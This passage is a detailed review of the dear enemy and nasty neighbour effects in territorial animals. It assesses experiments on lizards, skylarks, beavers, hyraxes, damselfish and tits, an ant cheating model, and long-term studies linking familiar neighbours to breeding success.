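Müller and Manser suggested that the nasty neighbour effect might be more common in social species, and Müller told Live Science that he expected similar results in wolves, lions, meerkats and chimpanzees. They argued that group living widens the gap in strength between neighbours and strangers, because a neighbour is a whole group while strangers often travel alone or in small parties. In solitary species, a neighbour and a floater are each one animal, and the floater may well be the more desperate.

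Group living may also make a neighbour's land more attractive. A solitary owner can use and patrol only a limited area, but a group can grow, and extra territory can support more members.

The argument about numbers doesn't explain every case in social species. Striped mice live in groups but look for food alone, so a breeding male normally meets one rival at a time, whether neighbour or stranger. Schradin and Schneider conclude that he responds to the threat from the individual rival rather than from the rival's group. Young females in his own group respond differently to neighbours, seeking them out as mates. An experiment that records only the response of the whole group would miss such differences.

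In their review, Christensen and Radford give banded mongooses, chimpanzees, a cichlid fish, weaver ants, queenless ants and a termite as examples of group-living species that show the nasty neighbour effect. They give green woodhoopoes and Eurasian badgers as examples of the dear enemy effect. Because these are only examples, they don't show which effect is more common. Three of the six nasty neighbour species are also social insects, and their colonies differ from mammal groups in so many ways that it is doubtful that the two should be compared.

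The review's classification of the cichlid is also questionable. It cites a 2016 experiment as evidence of the nasty neighbour effect in this fish, but later cites the same experiment for the finding that groups were more aggressive towards strangers. Friendly behaviour within the group increased more after intrusions by neighbours. If aggression is the measure, as in the definition of the nasty neighbour effect, the cichlid should be counted under the dear enemy effect, and the count becomes five to three.

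African wild dogs are another case against a general rule. Claase, Cherry and colleagues (2024), in *Size matters*, used camera traps to film the dogs at shared marking sites and concluded that they show a dear enemy effect whose strength depends on pack size. By the argument from numbers, the dogs should be good candidates for the reversal, because they live in packs and a larger pack is a greater threat.

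Christensen and Radford say that a proper comparison between social and solitary species will have to wait for more studies of groups. The comparison also needs records of how large the intruding parties were, because sorting species into social and solitary can't test whether numbers explain the reversal. If they do, the reversal should be less common in social species in which strangers arrive in large parties.

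### The queenless ant model

In the cases so far, neighbours take land, food or matings, but they could also do harm by moving in and living off the residents' work. *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2023) models this danger in *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, an ant without queens. Its ordinary workers reproduce and rear the brood when young, then work outside the nest when old. Some colonies also contain larger ants that reproduce but do not work. These cheats leave more offspring than the workers, so they spread, and a colony with too many of them collapses.

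Bairagya and Chakraborty model life in a colony as a prisoner's dilemma in which workers cooperate and cheats defect. Two workers paired together each get a payoff of 1. When a cheat is paired with a worker, the cheat gets 1.5 and the worker loses 0.01. Two cheats get nothing. Cheats do better than workers in any mixture, so an isolated colony always collapses.

Migration changes this because cheats move between colonies much more than workers do. The model draws on published estimates of roughly one migrant per 100 cheats and one per 100,000 workers in each generation. Let these rates be m for cheats and n for workers, and let h be hostility, defined as the chance that a migrant dies on arrival because the residents attack it. Cheats then lose hm of their number to hostile residents and workers lose hn, so the extra loss to cheats is

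h(m − n)

When the colonies have the same mixture of ants, this extra loss has to outweigh the advantage of cheating. In a colony almost entirely of workers, a cheat's advantage is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. In a colony almost entirely of cheats, it is 0.01, because cheats get nothing and a worker loses 0.01. If the extra loss is above 0.5, cheats can't spread among workers. If it is between 0.01 and 0.5, cheats and workers can each spread when rare, which makes it harder for a colony to fill up with cheats and collapse. If cheats and workers migrated at the same rate, the extra loss would be zero and no amount of hostility would help.

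The published migration rates make m − n about 0.00999, so even if residents killed every migrant, the extra loss would fall just short of 0.01. In the model, colonies with hostile residents can still survive at such rates, but typically with fewer cheats in one colony than in another. Under Bairagya and Chakraborty's condition, the colonies could collapse if they start with too few workers. The narrow margin is uncertain because the migration rates are rough estimates and the 0.01 is an assumed value.

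Researchers have observed the nasty neighbour effect in these ants. To study it, Bairagya and Chakraborty simulated five colonies in a ring, assuming that one immigrant in ten came from a distant colony and the rest from the colonies on either side. In one version, hostility was 0.75 towards near colonies and 0.5 towards distant ones, and in the other these values were reversed. The colonies avoided collapse at lower rates of cheat migration when they were more hostile to near colonies.

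The paper attributes the result to average hostility. With the nasty neighbour effect, an immigrant faces an average hostility of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725. With the dear enemy effect, the average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525. The simulation therefore compares colonies that differ in overall hostility, and it shows the benefit of hostility much more clearly than the benefit of treating neighbours worse. Residents in the model also lose nothing by attacking, so they would do best to attack every immigrant as readily as possible, including the distant ones.

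The model omits the effort of learning to recognise other colonies, which could explain why ants spare distant ants. If ants have to learn the smell of each foreign colony before they can recognise its members, learning is more worthwhile for colonies whose ants arrive often. Residents would then be more aggressive towards neighbours because they know them better. This would fit the weaver ants' difficulty in recognising outsiders from far away. A version of the model in which learning takes effort, and average hostility is the same in both treatments, could test the idea.

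### Strong neighbours and weak strangers

In these species, the reversal seems to require that neighbours can take something important and that strangers can take little. Song sparrows with fertile mates meet only the first condition, since a stranger could still take the whole territory, and their dear enemy effect disappears but does not reverse. Banded mongooses meet both, because neighbours can take over their territory and residents outnumber most strangers. Both conditions matter because, under the rule for when to defend, residents should attack neighbours more only if this prevents a larger loss than attacking strangers would.

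Crowding strengthens the first condition, as it may have done for the Californian warblers that attacked neighbours more than strangers, but it often coincides with food shortages. Female mound-building mice tend to be more aggressive towards immediate neighbours, particularly when pregnant, according to the review *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals*. Competition between neighbours increases in late summer, when there are more females and the food is less nutritious. Any of these changes could make a neighbour more dangerous, and observations alone can't separate their effects. If an experimenter gave extra food to half of a crowded population and the reversal persisted there, food shortage would be an unlikely cause.

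Neighbours have more reason to fight when food runs low on one territory but stays plentiful next door than when every territory is always poor. The hungry owner has a strong reason to expand and the other to resist, whereas an owner gains little by taking another poor territory. Where food fluctuates in this way, owners should become more aggressive towards particular neighbours after those neighbours' food has run low. Harriers would be a good species in which to test this, since researchers can count the prey on each territory.

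Neighbours of the same species also differ. *Dwarf mongooses pre-emptively alter their behaviour relative to the threat posed* reports that dwarf mongoose groups spent more time in areas associated with neighbouring groups of similar or slightly smaller size, and less time in areas associated with much larger ones (p = 0.003). The study compared neighbours only with other neighbours, so it can't show a nasty neighbour effect. But it suggests that an experiment could find either effect in one species, depending on whether the researchers happened to choose a large or small neighbouring group.

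### Species that treat neighbours and strangers alike

Some species show neither effect, probably for different reasons. Guinea baboons mostly ignore males from outside their social unit, familiar or not. Alpine marmots seem to regard every outsider as a threat. A dominant marmot that loses its position to an intruder usually suffers severe injuries and rarely survives, so it may have little reason to tolerate any outsider.

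In *Neighborhood bully*, researchers rubbed glass tubes on the scent glands of dominant male marmots and placed a neighbour's tube and a stranger's tube half a metre apart on another group's territory. In 41 trials, dominant residents showed no clear difference in how long they sniffed the two scents or how much they marked them. The males had noticed the scents, because in separate trials they sniffed a scented tube for about 8 to 11 seconds longer than a clean one. In yellow-bellied marmots, a related species, dominant females also spent similar amounts of time marking the scents of neighbouring and unfamiliar females.

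The experiment on Alpine marmots may have missed a difference between responses to neighbours and to strangers. The researchers put the tubes about half a metre from the entrance to the main burrow, so that the residents would find them. This was far from the shared boundary, so the residents may have treated a neighbour's scent like a stranger's. The scents also came only from dominant males, which already had territories and, as the researchers point out, never move to another. Neither neighbours nor strangers were therefore likely to try to replace the resident. Mature subordinates are the most likely to do so, but in 16 further trials the residents did not respond more strongly to strange subordinates than to strange dominant males. Only six of those trials used females and ten used males, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

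Christensen and Radford cite an experiment with droppings as a case in which dwarf mongooses appeared to respond similarly to neighbours and strangers. The experiment, reported in *Rival group scent induces changes in dwarf mongoose*, did find that the mongooses adjusted their immediate response to the level of threat. After inspecting a rival group's droppings, they also moved more slowly and covered less ground. An experiment that ends when the animals stop sniffing would not detect such later effects, and a difference between neighbours and strangers could in principle appear only then.

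## Experiments that separate the explanations

To tell the three explanations apart, researchers need to test intruders whose familiarity, danger and past behaviour do not vary together. In a species that shows the dear enemy effect, the simplest version of each explanation predicts the following responses. "Weak" means about the same as the response to a neighbour at its own boundary, and "strong" means about the same as the response to a stranger.

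| Intruder | Familiarity | Relative threat | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known neighbour at the wrong boundary | Weak | Strong, because it may want more land | Strong, because it has trespassed |
| An unfamiliar owner from the same neighbourhood | Strong | Weak, because it already has land | Strong, because the two rarely meet |
| A stranger met repeatedly | Weakens with each meeting | Strengthens if the stranger seems to want land, weakens if it seems settled | Weakens if the stranger holds back |
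| A familiar animal that has lost its territory | Weak | Strong, because it needs a new one | Unclear, because it has kept the peace but has no land left to lose |
| A neighbour that has just trespassed | Weak | Strong, if the trespass suggests that it wants more | Strong, but only towards that neighbour |

### Neighbours at the wrong boundary

Falls and Brooks (1975) tested territory holders by moving a neighbour to the wrong side of the territory. Skylarks respond to this test much as little owls do. Briefer, Aubin and Rybak (2009), in *Response to displaced neighbours in a territorial songbird with a large repertoire*, found that males responded less to an adjacent neighbour's song than to a stranger's at the shared boundary, but about equally to both at the opposite boundary.

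A strong response to a neighbour's song at the wrong boundary may not be evidence against the familiarity explanation, even though the song is equally familiar at both boundaries. Husak (2001), in *Neighbor Assessment and the Dear Enemy Phenomenon in Collared Lizards, Crotaphytus collaris*, pointed out that an owner might recognise a neighbour partly by its location. A neighbour in the wrong place would then seem to be a stranger, and the familiarity explanation would also predict a strong response.

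Husak tested this on a dam in Oklahoma, where male collared lizards defend territories among boulders. He tethered each intruder to a long pole with fishing line and set it on a piece of carpet so it couldn't hide in a crevice. Each of 22 resident males faced a neighbour at the usual boundary, a neighbour at the opposite boundary and a stranger at the usual boundary, on different days and in random order. Each stranger's body length was within a millimetre of the usual neighbour's.

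Residents responded later and less aggressively to neighbours in their usual place than to strangers (p ≤ 0.005 on all four measures). They were about as aggressive towards displaced neighbours as towards strangers. On average they were slightly more aggressive towards displaced neighbours, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11 on three of the measures).

Husak also put each of 13 males in a pen outside any of their territories, once with a neighbour and once with a stranger. The males took longer to respond to the neighbour and directed fewer aggressive acts at it. Male collared lizards can therefore recognise a neighbour away from its territory, so they probably did not mistake the displaced neighbours they attacked for strangers. However, they may recognise each other more easily in a small pen than across a boulder field.

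The asymmetric war of attrition can explain some extra aggression towards a displaced neighbour. The owner still knows how strong the neighbour is but no longer knows how much it wants the land, whereas it knows neither about a stranger. Mistakes about who will win should therefore be most common with strangers, less common with displaced neighbours and least common with neighbours in their usual place. Long fights should follow the same order. Husak argues that his results contradict this, because displaced neighbours met at least as much aggression as strangers. But with 22 lizards, he could not rule out a small difference in the predicted direction.

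The order was clearer in *Signal use by collared lizards, Crotaphytus collaris* (Husak 2004). Residents displayed at and attacked displaced neighbours most, strangers somewhat less, and neighbours in their usual place least. The two studies had much the same design and may have used some of the same lizards, so the later one may not independently confirm the earlier.

Both relative threat and reciprocity could explain these results, since a neighbour at the opposite boundary may want more land and has also trespassed. If residents are retaliating, they should remain aggressive after the neighbour goes home, as hooded warblers did. Because Husak randomised the order of the encounters, one could check whether residents were harsher towards a neighbour at his usual boundary if they had already met him at the opposite one.

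The results from the pen are harder to explain by relative threat. Neither male had land to lose there, yet residents were more aggressive towards strangers. Husak suggests that neighbours have already settled which of them is dominant, while a resident and a stranger still have to find out. This resembles Getty's idea that animals fight to learn about each other, although Husak rejects that idea as an explanation for aggression at boundaries.

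### Unfamiliar animals from the same neighbourhood

In a 2010 experiment, Briefer and colleagues tested 17 male skylarks from two groups of 16 and 19 territory owners near Paris. Each male heard 90 seconds of song from an adjacent neighbour, from a male two or three territories away on the same side, and from an owner in another group about seven kilometres away. The loudspeaker stood five metres inside the subject's territory, near the boundary with the adjacent neighbour.

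The males responded more strongly to strangers than to adjacent neighbours (p < 0.001) or distant neighbours (p = 0.03). They tended to respond slightly more to distant neighbours than to adjacent ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36).

To test whether the subjects could have known the distant neighbours' songs, Briefer and colleagues broadcast a song across open land and re-recorded it. The song was badly degraded at 200 metres and lost in background noise at 400. The distant neighbours lived 230 to 570 metres from the subjects, so most were probably hard to hear. However, skylarks often sing high in the air, and their songs may carry farther from there than from the loudspeaker, which was two metres above the ground. The subjects may therefore have been more familiar with the distant neighbours' songs than this test suggests.

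The birds probably recognised local phrases. The seven males whose songs the researchers analysed shared about as many syllables and sequences with distant neighbours as with adjacent ones, but no sequences with strangers. In *How to Identify Dear Enemies*, Briefer, Aubin and colleagues (2008) had already inserted such phrases into strangers' songs, and males responded to the altered songs much as they did to a neighbour's.

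An owner can't know how well an unfamiliar male fights or whether he keeps to his own side of a boundary. Reciprocity and the versions of the familiarity explanation that involve fighting require such knowledge, so they can't explain why skylarks tolerate distant neighbours. Relative threat fits this tolerance, because a male with a territory nearby has little need for another. The strangers in this experiment had territories too, but skylarks may treat local phrases as a sign that the singer has settled, which would usually be correct if newcomers sing differently. Habituation fits equally well, because a male hears the shared phrases all day without consequence and may respond less to them whoever is singing.

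The phrases alone can't explain the response, because an adjacent neighbour also sings them and still provoked a strong response at the opposite boundary. The distant neighbour was unfamiliar, but his song came from roughly the right direction. Skylarks may care more about where a local song comes from than about whether they know the singer, though this relies on comparing two separate experiments.

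The skylark result may not apply to other birds. Briefer and colleagues note that song sparrows and ortolan buntings usually react strongly to non-adjacent males that share their dialect. The researchers suggest that skylarks differ because human activity has broken their habitat into separate patches with distinctive songs.

Eurasian beavers responded more strongly to some distant neighbours than to strangers. In *Distant neighbours*, researchers presented residents with scent from beavers two territories away and from strangers beyond the species' known dispersal distance. They expected a weaker response to dominant distant neighbours than to dominant strangers, because those neighbours owned territories. They expected the opposite for subordinates, because nearby subordinates were likely to leave home and look for a territory.

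Only the prediction about subordinates held, and only in male residents. These males responded more strongly to subordinate distant neighbours, especially male ones, than to subordinate strangers. They did not distinguish between dominant distant neighbours and dominant strangers, and female residents did not discriminate.

Familiarity can't explain why males responded more to the nearer subordinates. The researchers suggest that nearby subordinates intrude repeatedly when they try to disperse, whereas a subordinate from beyond the dispersal distance will probably never arrive. The failed prediction about dominant beavers is only weak evidence against the relative threat explanation, since a distant neighbour and a stranger with its own territory may both have little reason to move. In the 2002 beaver experiment, residents responded more to floaters than to neighbouring owners. Together,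 the two experiments suggest that beavers respond most to animals that need a territory and live close enough to take theirs.

### Repeated meetings

Habituation predicts that a resident will respond less each time it hears the same stranger. Rock hyraxes, small social mammals whose males sing, provide a test. Males reply more to familiar males' songs than to strangers' songs, a form of the nasty neighbour effect. Goll, Demartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Male hyraxes increase countersinging as strangers become ‘nasty neighbours’*, played strangers' songs to wild groups in Israel's Ein Gedi Nature Reserve, in 16 series of three to seven playbacks (79 in all).

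Males became more likely to reply to a stranger as time passed, regardless of how many times they had heard its song, which is not what habituation predicts. Goll and colleagues suggest that a stranger may seem more threatening once it no longer appears to be passing through. This is plausible because at least ten of the series used songs from bachelors, which might want to replace a resident male. Alternatively, males may see little risk in replying to a stranger they never meet.

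But replying to a song is much milder than fighting, and a general increase in singing over the season could produce the same result. Playing a new stranger's song late in each series would help separate these possibilities. If males replied to it as readily as to the stranger they had been hearing for weeks, they would probably just be singing more.

Christensen and Radford describe a 2014 experiment in which Monclús and colleagues repeatedly exposed European rabbits to a neighbour's scent by placing its droppings in their territories. The rabbits responded more and more strongly. If familiarity were enough to reduce aggression, their response should have weakened. But droppings inside a territory are also evidence of trespass, and Christensen and Radford interpret the result as a breakdown in relations between neighbours. Like the response of warblers and song sparrows to a trespassing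 neighbour, the rabbits' response fits both relative threat and reciprocity.

Other species may well habituate to their neighbours. *Familiarity mediated by body size predicts intraspecific aggression in farming damselfishes* cites work by Bee and Gerhardt proposing that habituation reduces aggression between neighbouring male bullfrogs. The difference may depend on what the neighbour appears to be doing. A rabbit might pose a new danger if its droppings keep appearing inside another's territory, whereas a frog that calls from the same spot every night does not.

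### Body size and song

The 2025 damselfish experiment in Honduras tested how familiarity and body size together affect aggression. Divers put neighbours and non-neighbours in clear bottles and placed them, one at a time, in the middle of 17 residents' territories. The researchers counted the residents' bites and rams for three minutes. They estimated about 8 attacks on smaller neighbours, 5.5 on smaller non-neighbours, 4.8 on larger non-neighbours and 3.6 on larger neighbours.

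The researchers conclude that residents were more aggressive towards neighbours overall, and they favour threat over familiarity as the explanation. However, the evidence for this difference is weak. Their analysis gives a 74% probability that neighbours and non-neighbours received the same response, which they count as evidence of a difference because it is below 95%. The evidence that residents attacked smaller fish more than larger ones is much stronger. The divers also didn't bring neighbours to the middle of the territory from the direction of their own territory, so the experiment is closer to a wrong-boundary test than to a normal meeting between neighbours.

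Body size seemed to matter more when the intruder was a neighbour. Familiarity may help a resident judge which opponents it can beat, which would make it more aggressive towards weaker neighbours and less aggressive towards stronger ones. But the experiment included only six larger neighbours, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

Some territory owners may be unable to tell neighbours from strangers. *Vocal Complexity Constrains the Dear Enemy Effect* proposes that this could happen when songs are simple and similar. The researchers played neighbours' and strangers' songs to 20 male coal tits and 23 male green-backed tits in north-western China. A coal tit used about 4.5 types of syllable on average, and a green-backed tit about 2.

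Nineteen coal tits approached a stranger's song and sixteen approached a neighbour's. Those that responded came closer and flew more when they heard a stranger. Only six green-backed tits approached a stranger's song, and none approached a neighbour's. The paper concludes from a statistical model (p = 0.915) that green-backed tits don't discriminate between neighbours and strangers.

That conclusion is doubtful because the model becomes unreliable when no bird responds to one of the songs. A simpler test uses only the six male green-backed tits that responded to one song but not the other. If neighbours' and strangers' songs were equally likely to provoke a response, the chance that all six males would respond to the same type is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The same test for coal tits gives a probability of at least 0.25. On this measure, the evidence for discrimination is stronger in green-backed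 tits, although coal tits also discriminated in how closely they approached and how much they flew.

The green-backed tits may have had little motivation to respond, and the researchers did not test this with a stronger stimulus. Even if these birds can't distinguish neighbours from strangers, comparing two species is weak evidence that their simple songs are the reason. Complex songs don't prevent discrimination, since skylarks can do it with an average of about 340 syllables each.

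### How well each explanation does

Familiarity is the least able of the explanations to account for the effect on its own, because the lizards and rabbits became more aggressive towards animals they already knew. But some evidence supports it. In the pen, collared lizards were less aggressive towards neighbours than strangers even when no territory was at stake, and the cichlids in the 2015 experiment displayed less at familiar rivals than at strangers of the same status.

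The relative-threat explanation fits more of the results. The beaver and hyrax experiments are the most persuasive because the researchers predicted the stronger responses instead of inferring the threat from them afterwards. It would still help to know how often dispersing beavers or newly arrived hyraxes displace residents.

Reciprocity may operate between adjacent neighbours, but the results of these experiments can all be explained without it. Skylarks tolerated distant males even though those males had few chances to trespass or retaliate, which counts against reciprocity as a general explanation.

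### Mechanism and evolutionary advantage

The habituation and relative threat explanations can both be true. Habituation could be how an animal comes to respond less to a neighbour, while relative threat is why natural selection favours the weaker response.

A skylark could ignore neighbours that stay at home and challenge those that move without understanding what they want. It would only need to stop responding to a song that always comes from the same direction and respond again when the song comes from elsewhere. Selection could favour this kind of habituation because neighbours that move are more likely to take something, so the bird saves effort without leaving its territory undefended.

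Wrong-boundary playbacks therefore can't rule out habituation that depends on location. The collared lizards are better evidence against it, though only for their own species, because they were less aggressive towards neighbours than towards strangers even in the pen. If they had habituated to neighbours only in particular places, they should have treated both alike in the pen.

A simple mechanism can also produce mistakes. Skylarks responded weakly to strangers' songs after researchers inserted local phrases into them. Relative threat could still explain why the response evolved, provided that wild males that sing local phrases are usually settled. Recording the songs of floaters near established groups would help test that assumption. If many floaters sang the local phrases, the phrases would be a poor way to identify harmless males.

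### The missing experiment

There still seems to be no field experiment on how owners treat a familiar neighbour that has lost its territory. The closest may be a 2008 study of male root voles by Rosell, Gundersen and Le Galliard, which found that territory ownership and familiarity both affected how much the voles invested in defence. Testing a former neighbour at an established boundary would show whether its loss of territory changes the owner's response to an animal it already knows.

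In songbirds, a researcher could capture a male, wait until another male had held his territory for several days, and then play the first male's song to a neighbour from their old shared boundary. The neighbour would know the singer well, so the familiarity explanation predicts a weak response. The relative threat explanation predicts a strong one, because the displaced male now needs a territory.

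The experiment would need a control, since an owner might respond strongly to any neighbour that returned after several days of silence. The researcher could keep other males captive for just as long while preventing newcomers from taking their territories, then play their songs in the same way. A stronger response to the males that had lost their territories would be good evidence for relative threat. Equal responses would be harder to interpret, because the owner might not have realised that the newcomer had left its old neighbour without a territory.

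## Whether animals with long-standing neighbours do better

A territorial animal that fights its neighbours less than strangers doesn't necessarily raise more young by keeping the same neighbours, because the time and energy it saves may be too little to matter. To find out, researchers have to compare animals whose neighbours stay with animals whose neighbours change, and count how many survive or how many young they raise. This takes years of records on marked animals, so there are few such studies, and most are of birds.

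### Red-winged blackbirds

In *Familiar neighbors enhance breeding success in birds*, Beletsky and Orians (1989) used ten years of records on red-winged blackbirds and found that males with familiar neighbours fledged significantly more young a year, on average, than males without them. The difference arose because males with familiar neighbours attracted more females, several of which may nest on one male's territory.

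It is less clear why females settled there. A male with fewer boundary disputes may have more time to court. Females may also benefit if males that know each other are more willing to attack predators together.

The benefit is probably smaller than it looks when measured by the number of fledglings. If the number of females in a marsh is fixed, a male with a larger harem leaves fewer females for other males, so males with long-standing neighbours may do better without the population producing any more young. A male also doesn't father every chick on his territory, so his familiar neighbours could have fathered some of the extra fledglings.

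### Great tits and red squirrels

Great tits are small woodland songbirds, and biologists have followed one population in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, since the 1960s. Grabowska-Zhang, Wilkin and Sheldon (2012), in *Effects of neighbor familiarity on reproductive success in the great tit*, analysed 41 years of records from this population. They counted a neighbour as familiar if the two birds had shared a boundary the year before. Birds had between 0 and 11 familiar neighbours, but on average only a tenth of a bird's neighbours were familiar, because few great tits survive from one year to the next. Birds of both sexes were more likely to fledge young if they had more familiar neighbours, and females with more familiar neighbours also laid larger clutches.

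Joint defence of nests might explain part of this. *Long-term familiarity promotes joining in neighbour nest defence* (Grabowska-Zhang, Sheldon and Hinde, 2012) found that great tits were more likely to help defend a neighbour's nest if they had shared a boundary the previous year. According to the news report *Great tits join forces to defend neighbours' nests*, at least one neighbour joined in at 12 of 16 nests where the birds already knew each other. Mobbing a predator can save eggs and chicks, but it doesn't increase the number of eggs laid, so the larger clutches need another explanation.

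*Social familiarity and spatially variable environments independently determine reproductive fitness* (Gokcekus, Firth and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 58 years and allowed for differences between parts of the wood. Faye Romero's summary for the American Society of Naturalists reports that females with more familiar neighbours laid earlier and had larger clutches. Males with more familiar neighbours did no better than other males. Both sexes did better with a partner they had bred with before.

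The lack of an effect in males is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiar neighbours help by sparing a male from fighting. A male and his mate share one clutch, so any such benefit should appear in his records too. Perhaps the female's own familiarity with neighbouring birds matters more, but the records don't show why it would.

North American red squirrels live alone and defend their territories against each other. Siracusa, Boutin and colleagues reported in 2020 that familiar neighbours improved the squirrels' survival and reproduction, but having relatives nearby did not. Separating familiarity from kinship is useful because relatives often live close together and may treat each other gently just because they are related. In southern pied babblers, African birds that live in groups, *Kinship, dear enemies, and costly combat* reports shorter conflicts between related groups, even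 when they met less often. Conflicts between unrelated groups were also shorter if the groups were more familiar with each other.

### Why good territories keep their neighbours

Animals on good land tend to survive, and so do their neighbours. They will therefore have more familiar neighbours and raise more young, even if familiarity has no effect.

A researcher who ignores habitat may credit familiar neighbours with a benefit they don't provide. Suppose a wood has equal numbers of returning owners in a rich half and a poor half. Owners raise six young in the rich half and four in the poor half, whoever lives next door. Each has one neighbour, whose chance of surviving the winter is 60% in the rich half and 40% in the poor half. Among owners that still have their old neighbour, 60% live in the rich half, so they average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 young. Owners with a new neighbour average 4.8,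 and the difference of 0.4 young is due entirely to habitat.

Differences in land affect how well great tits breed. Wilkin (2006) estimated the size of territories around some 8,000 occupied nest boxes over 41 years. Birds on larger territories laid more eggs and produced heavier fledglings, which were more likely to survive to breed.

The owner's age causes a similar problem. A bird breeding for the first time can't have a neighbour from the year before, so researchers who don't allow for age are partly comparing experienced birds with beginners. Strong animals also tend to keep their territories for longer, which gives them more time to gain long-standing neighbours. An animal that stays in one place may keep its mate as well, so Gokcekus and colleagues measured familiarity with partners and with neighbours separately.

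*The impact of social structure on breeding strategies in an island bird* reports that birds which spent more time together before breeding also nested closer together. When the researchers allowed for the birds' attachment to particular habitats, that attachment seemed to be the main reason for the link.

Beletsky and Orians addressed much of this by comparing the same males on the same territories in different years. The males had significantly larger harems in the years when they had familiar neighbours, which lasting differences between males or territories can't explain. Age or weather might explain it, because a male is usually older by the time his neighbours are familiar, and a mild winter might keep both neighbours and females alive. Beletsky and Orians report that their data didn't support the alternative explanations they considered.

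Siracusa (2019) used the same approach to study how red squirrels spend their time, with records from 1995 to 2004 that followed individual squirrels as their neighbours changed. Siracusa predicted that squirrels would spend less time defending their territories and more time in the nest as their neighbours became more familiar. Following individuals matters because a squirrel that spends little time defending its territory may simply be calm or have little worth stealing.

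The 2023 great tit study instead adjusted statistically for habitat quality and for the tendency of nearby nests to have similar results. The association in females remained, but this adjustment can only account for differences that the researchers measured or that nearby nests share, and a female's own condition may fall into neither group.

An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. Researchers could choose territory owners at random, remove one neighbour of each, and let newcomers settle. They could then compare these owners' breeding success with that of owners whose neighbours they had caught and put back. Chance, rather than the quality of the land, would then decide which owners lost a neighbour.

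### A study that found no benefit

Reichert, Crane and colleagues (2022), in *No reproductive fitness benefits of dear enemy behaviour in a territorial songbird*, asked whether male great tits that readily become less aggressive towards a neighbour raise more young. At eight sites in southern Ireland, they simulated a new neighbour's arrival by playing one male's song nine times beside each subject's territory, then played a stranger's song. Males generally approached and sang less as the playbacks went on.

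Of 51 males, 15 ignored the last playback of the neighbour but responded to the stranger, and the researchers classed these as showing dear enemy behaviour. Another 15 responded to both, and 21 responded to neither. The researchers then monitored the nests and used genetic tests to identify the chicks each male had fathered. Males that showed dear enemy behaviour didn't lose more paternity than the others, but they didn't raise more young either.

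The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers compared the number of young fledged by 47 males and estimated a difference of −0.42 (standard error 0.35). On the logarithmic scale usual for counts, this means that dear enemy males fledged about a third fewer young, with a 95% range from 67% fewer to 30% more. If dear enemy behaviour increased the number of fledglings by 20%, a study with this standard error would have about an 8% chance of a statistically significant result. For an 80% chance, dear enemy males would have to fledge about 2.7 times as many young as the others. Many broods failed completely, which made a difference harder to detect.

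The classification may also have made the comparison less clear. The main analysis put the 21 males that responded to neither song in the group without dear enemy behaviour, although failing to respond does not show whether a bird can tell neighbours from strangers. Excluding these males reduced the sample to 28 and hardly changed the estimate (−0.33, standard error 0.37).

Reichert described an earlier version of the study with its data in 2020. In that version, males that learned to recognise the neighbour raised a lower total weight of young, which suggested that males that relax too quickly might be at a disadvantage. The published analysis doesn't strongly support this. In it, the average chick of a dear enemy male weighed an estimated 0.78 grams less, with a standard error of 0.94.

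These results don't contradict those from blackbirds and from Wytham Woods, because those long-term studies tested whether it helps to have real neighbours that stay, whereas the experiment in Ireland tested whether males that relax more readily also breed more successfully. The neighbour in that experiment was a loudspeaker, which couldn't settle a boundary, hold back from trespassing or help to mob a predator, so a male had little to gain by being on good terms with it.

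### What happens when a neighbour is replaced

When a newcomer takes over a neighbouring territory, the owner has to settle that boundary again, and neighbours on the other sides may join in if the vacancy gives them a chance to expand.

Attack rates early in a breeding season give some idea of how much effort animals put into new boundaries. Ramellini, Nyaguthii and colleagues (2025), in *Non‐breeding social behaviour as an investment in reducing future territoriality costs*, cite a study in which two Australian honeyeater species attacked significantly more often early in the season than during its core. Male pumpkinseed sunfish also attacked most early in the season and less as it went on. Other things change during a season too, such as the presence of eggs and young, so new boundaries may account for only part of the difference.

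A study of Seychelles warblers found that neighbouring males fought less often when they were familiar with each other. Males with familiar neighbours also weighed more and showed fewer signs of physiological damage. Males in good condition may keep their neighbours for longer, so this does not prove that unfamiliar neighbours caused the damage. In pied babblers, however, territorial conflicts did cause significant weight loss.

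Losing a neighbour can also benefit an owner, who may take some of the empty land or end up with a weaker neighbour. Whether turnover harms an owner overall therefore depends on who arrives and how soon. Green woodhoopoe groups are less likely to lose their territory when they have familiar neighbours, so a change of neighbours could be dangerous for them.

### Keeping the neighbourhood together over winter

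Almost half of bird species hold a territory only for part of the year or defend one weakly. In many of these species, birds tolerate each other and form flocks outside the breeding season, then have to set up territories again in spring. Ramellini and colleagues propose that these birds can make this easier by spending the winter with their old neighbours.

They suggest three ways this could work. Neighbours that meet in winter stay familiar with each other. Together, they may keep outsiders from settling on their former territories. They may also help each other survive, so that fewer newcomers appear in spring. Ramellini and colleagues call this last benefit interdependence, because an owner gains from its neighbour's survival even if the neighbour never helps in return.

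A hypothetical owner with five neighbours illustrates the possible saving. Settling a boundary takes 0.5 units of effort with an old neighbour and 2 with a newcomer. If each neighbour has a 50% chance of surviving the winter and newcomers replace those that die, the owner's expected effort in spring is 5 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) = 6.25 units. If flocking together raises each neighbour's chance of survival to 60%, the expected effort falls to 5.5 units. Flocking with these neighbours therefore benefits the owner if it takes less than 0.75 units of effort, even if it does nothing for the owner's own survival.

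The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Godard tested memory directly and found that hooded warblers still recognised their neighbours' songs after the long non-breeding season. This supports the idea that old boundaries can carry over from one year to the next, but it weakens the case for winter socialising, because a bird that remembers its neighbours doesn't have to spend the winter with them.

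Several species spend time with their neighbours in winter. Neighbouring groups of superb fairywrens, small Australian songbirds, join into larger groups, and great tits that spend the winter together are more likely to become neighbours in spring. Both findings are observational, and the great tits could become neighbours because they prefer the same part of a wood.

Some evidence suggests that company helps birds survive. Larger groups of superb fairywrens survived the winter better, though larger groups may also have better land. A comparison across many species found higher adult survival in those that flock. When researchers presented fairywrens with model predators, the birds performed risky distraction displays mainly for individuals with which they had close social ties. This is good evidence that fairywrens help their close associates, but the experiment didn't measure how many lives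 that help saves.

The idea that winter flocks keep outsiders away is still a prediction. If it is right, outsiders should turn up less often in the middle of the neighbours' joint area than at its edges.

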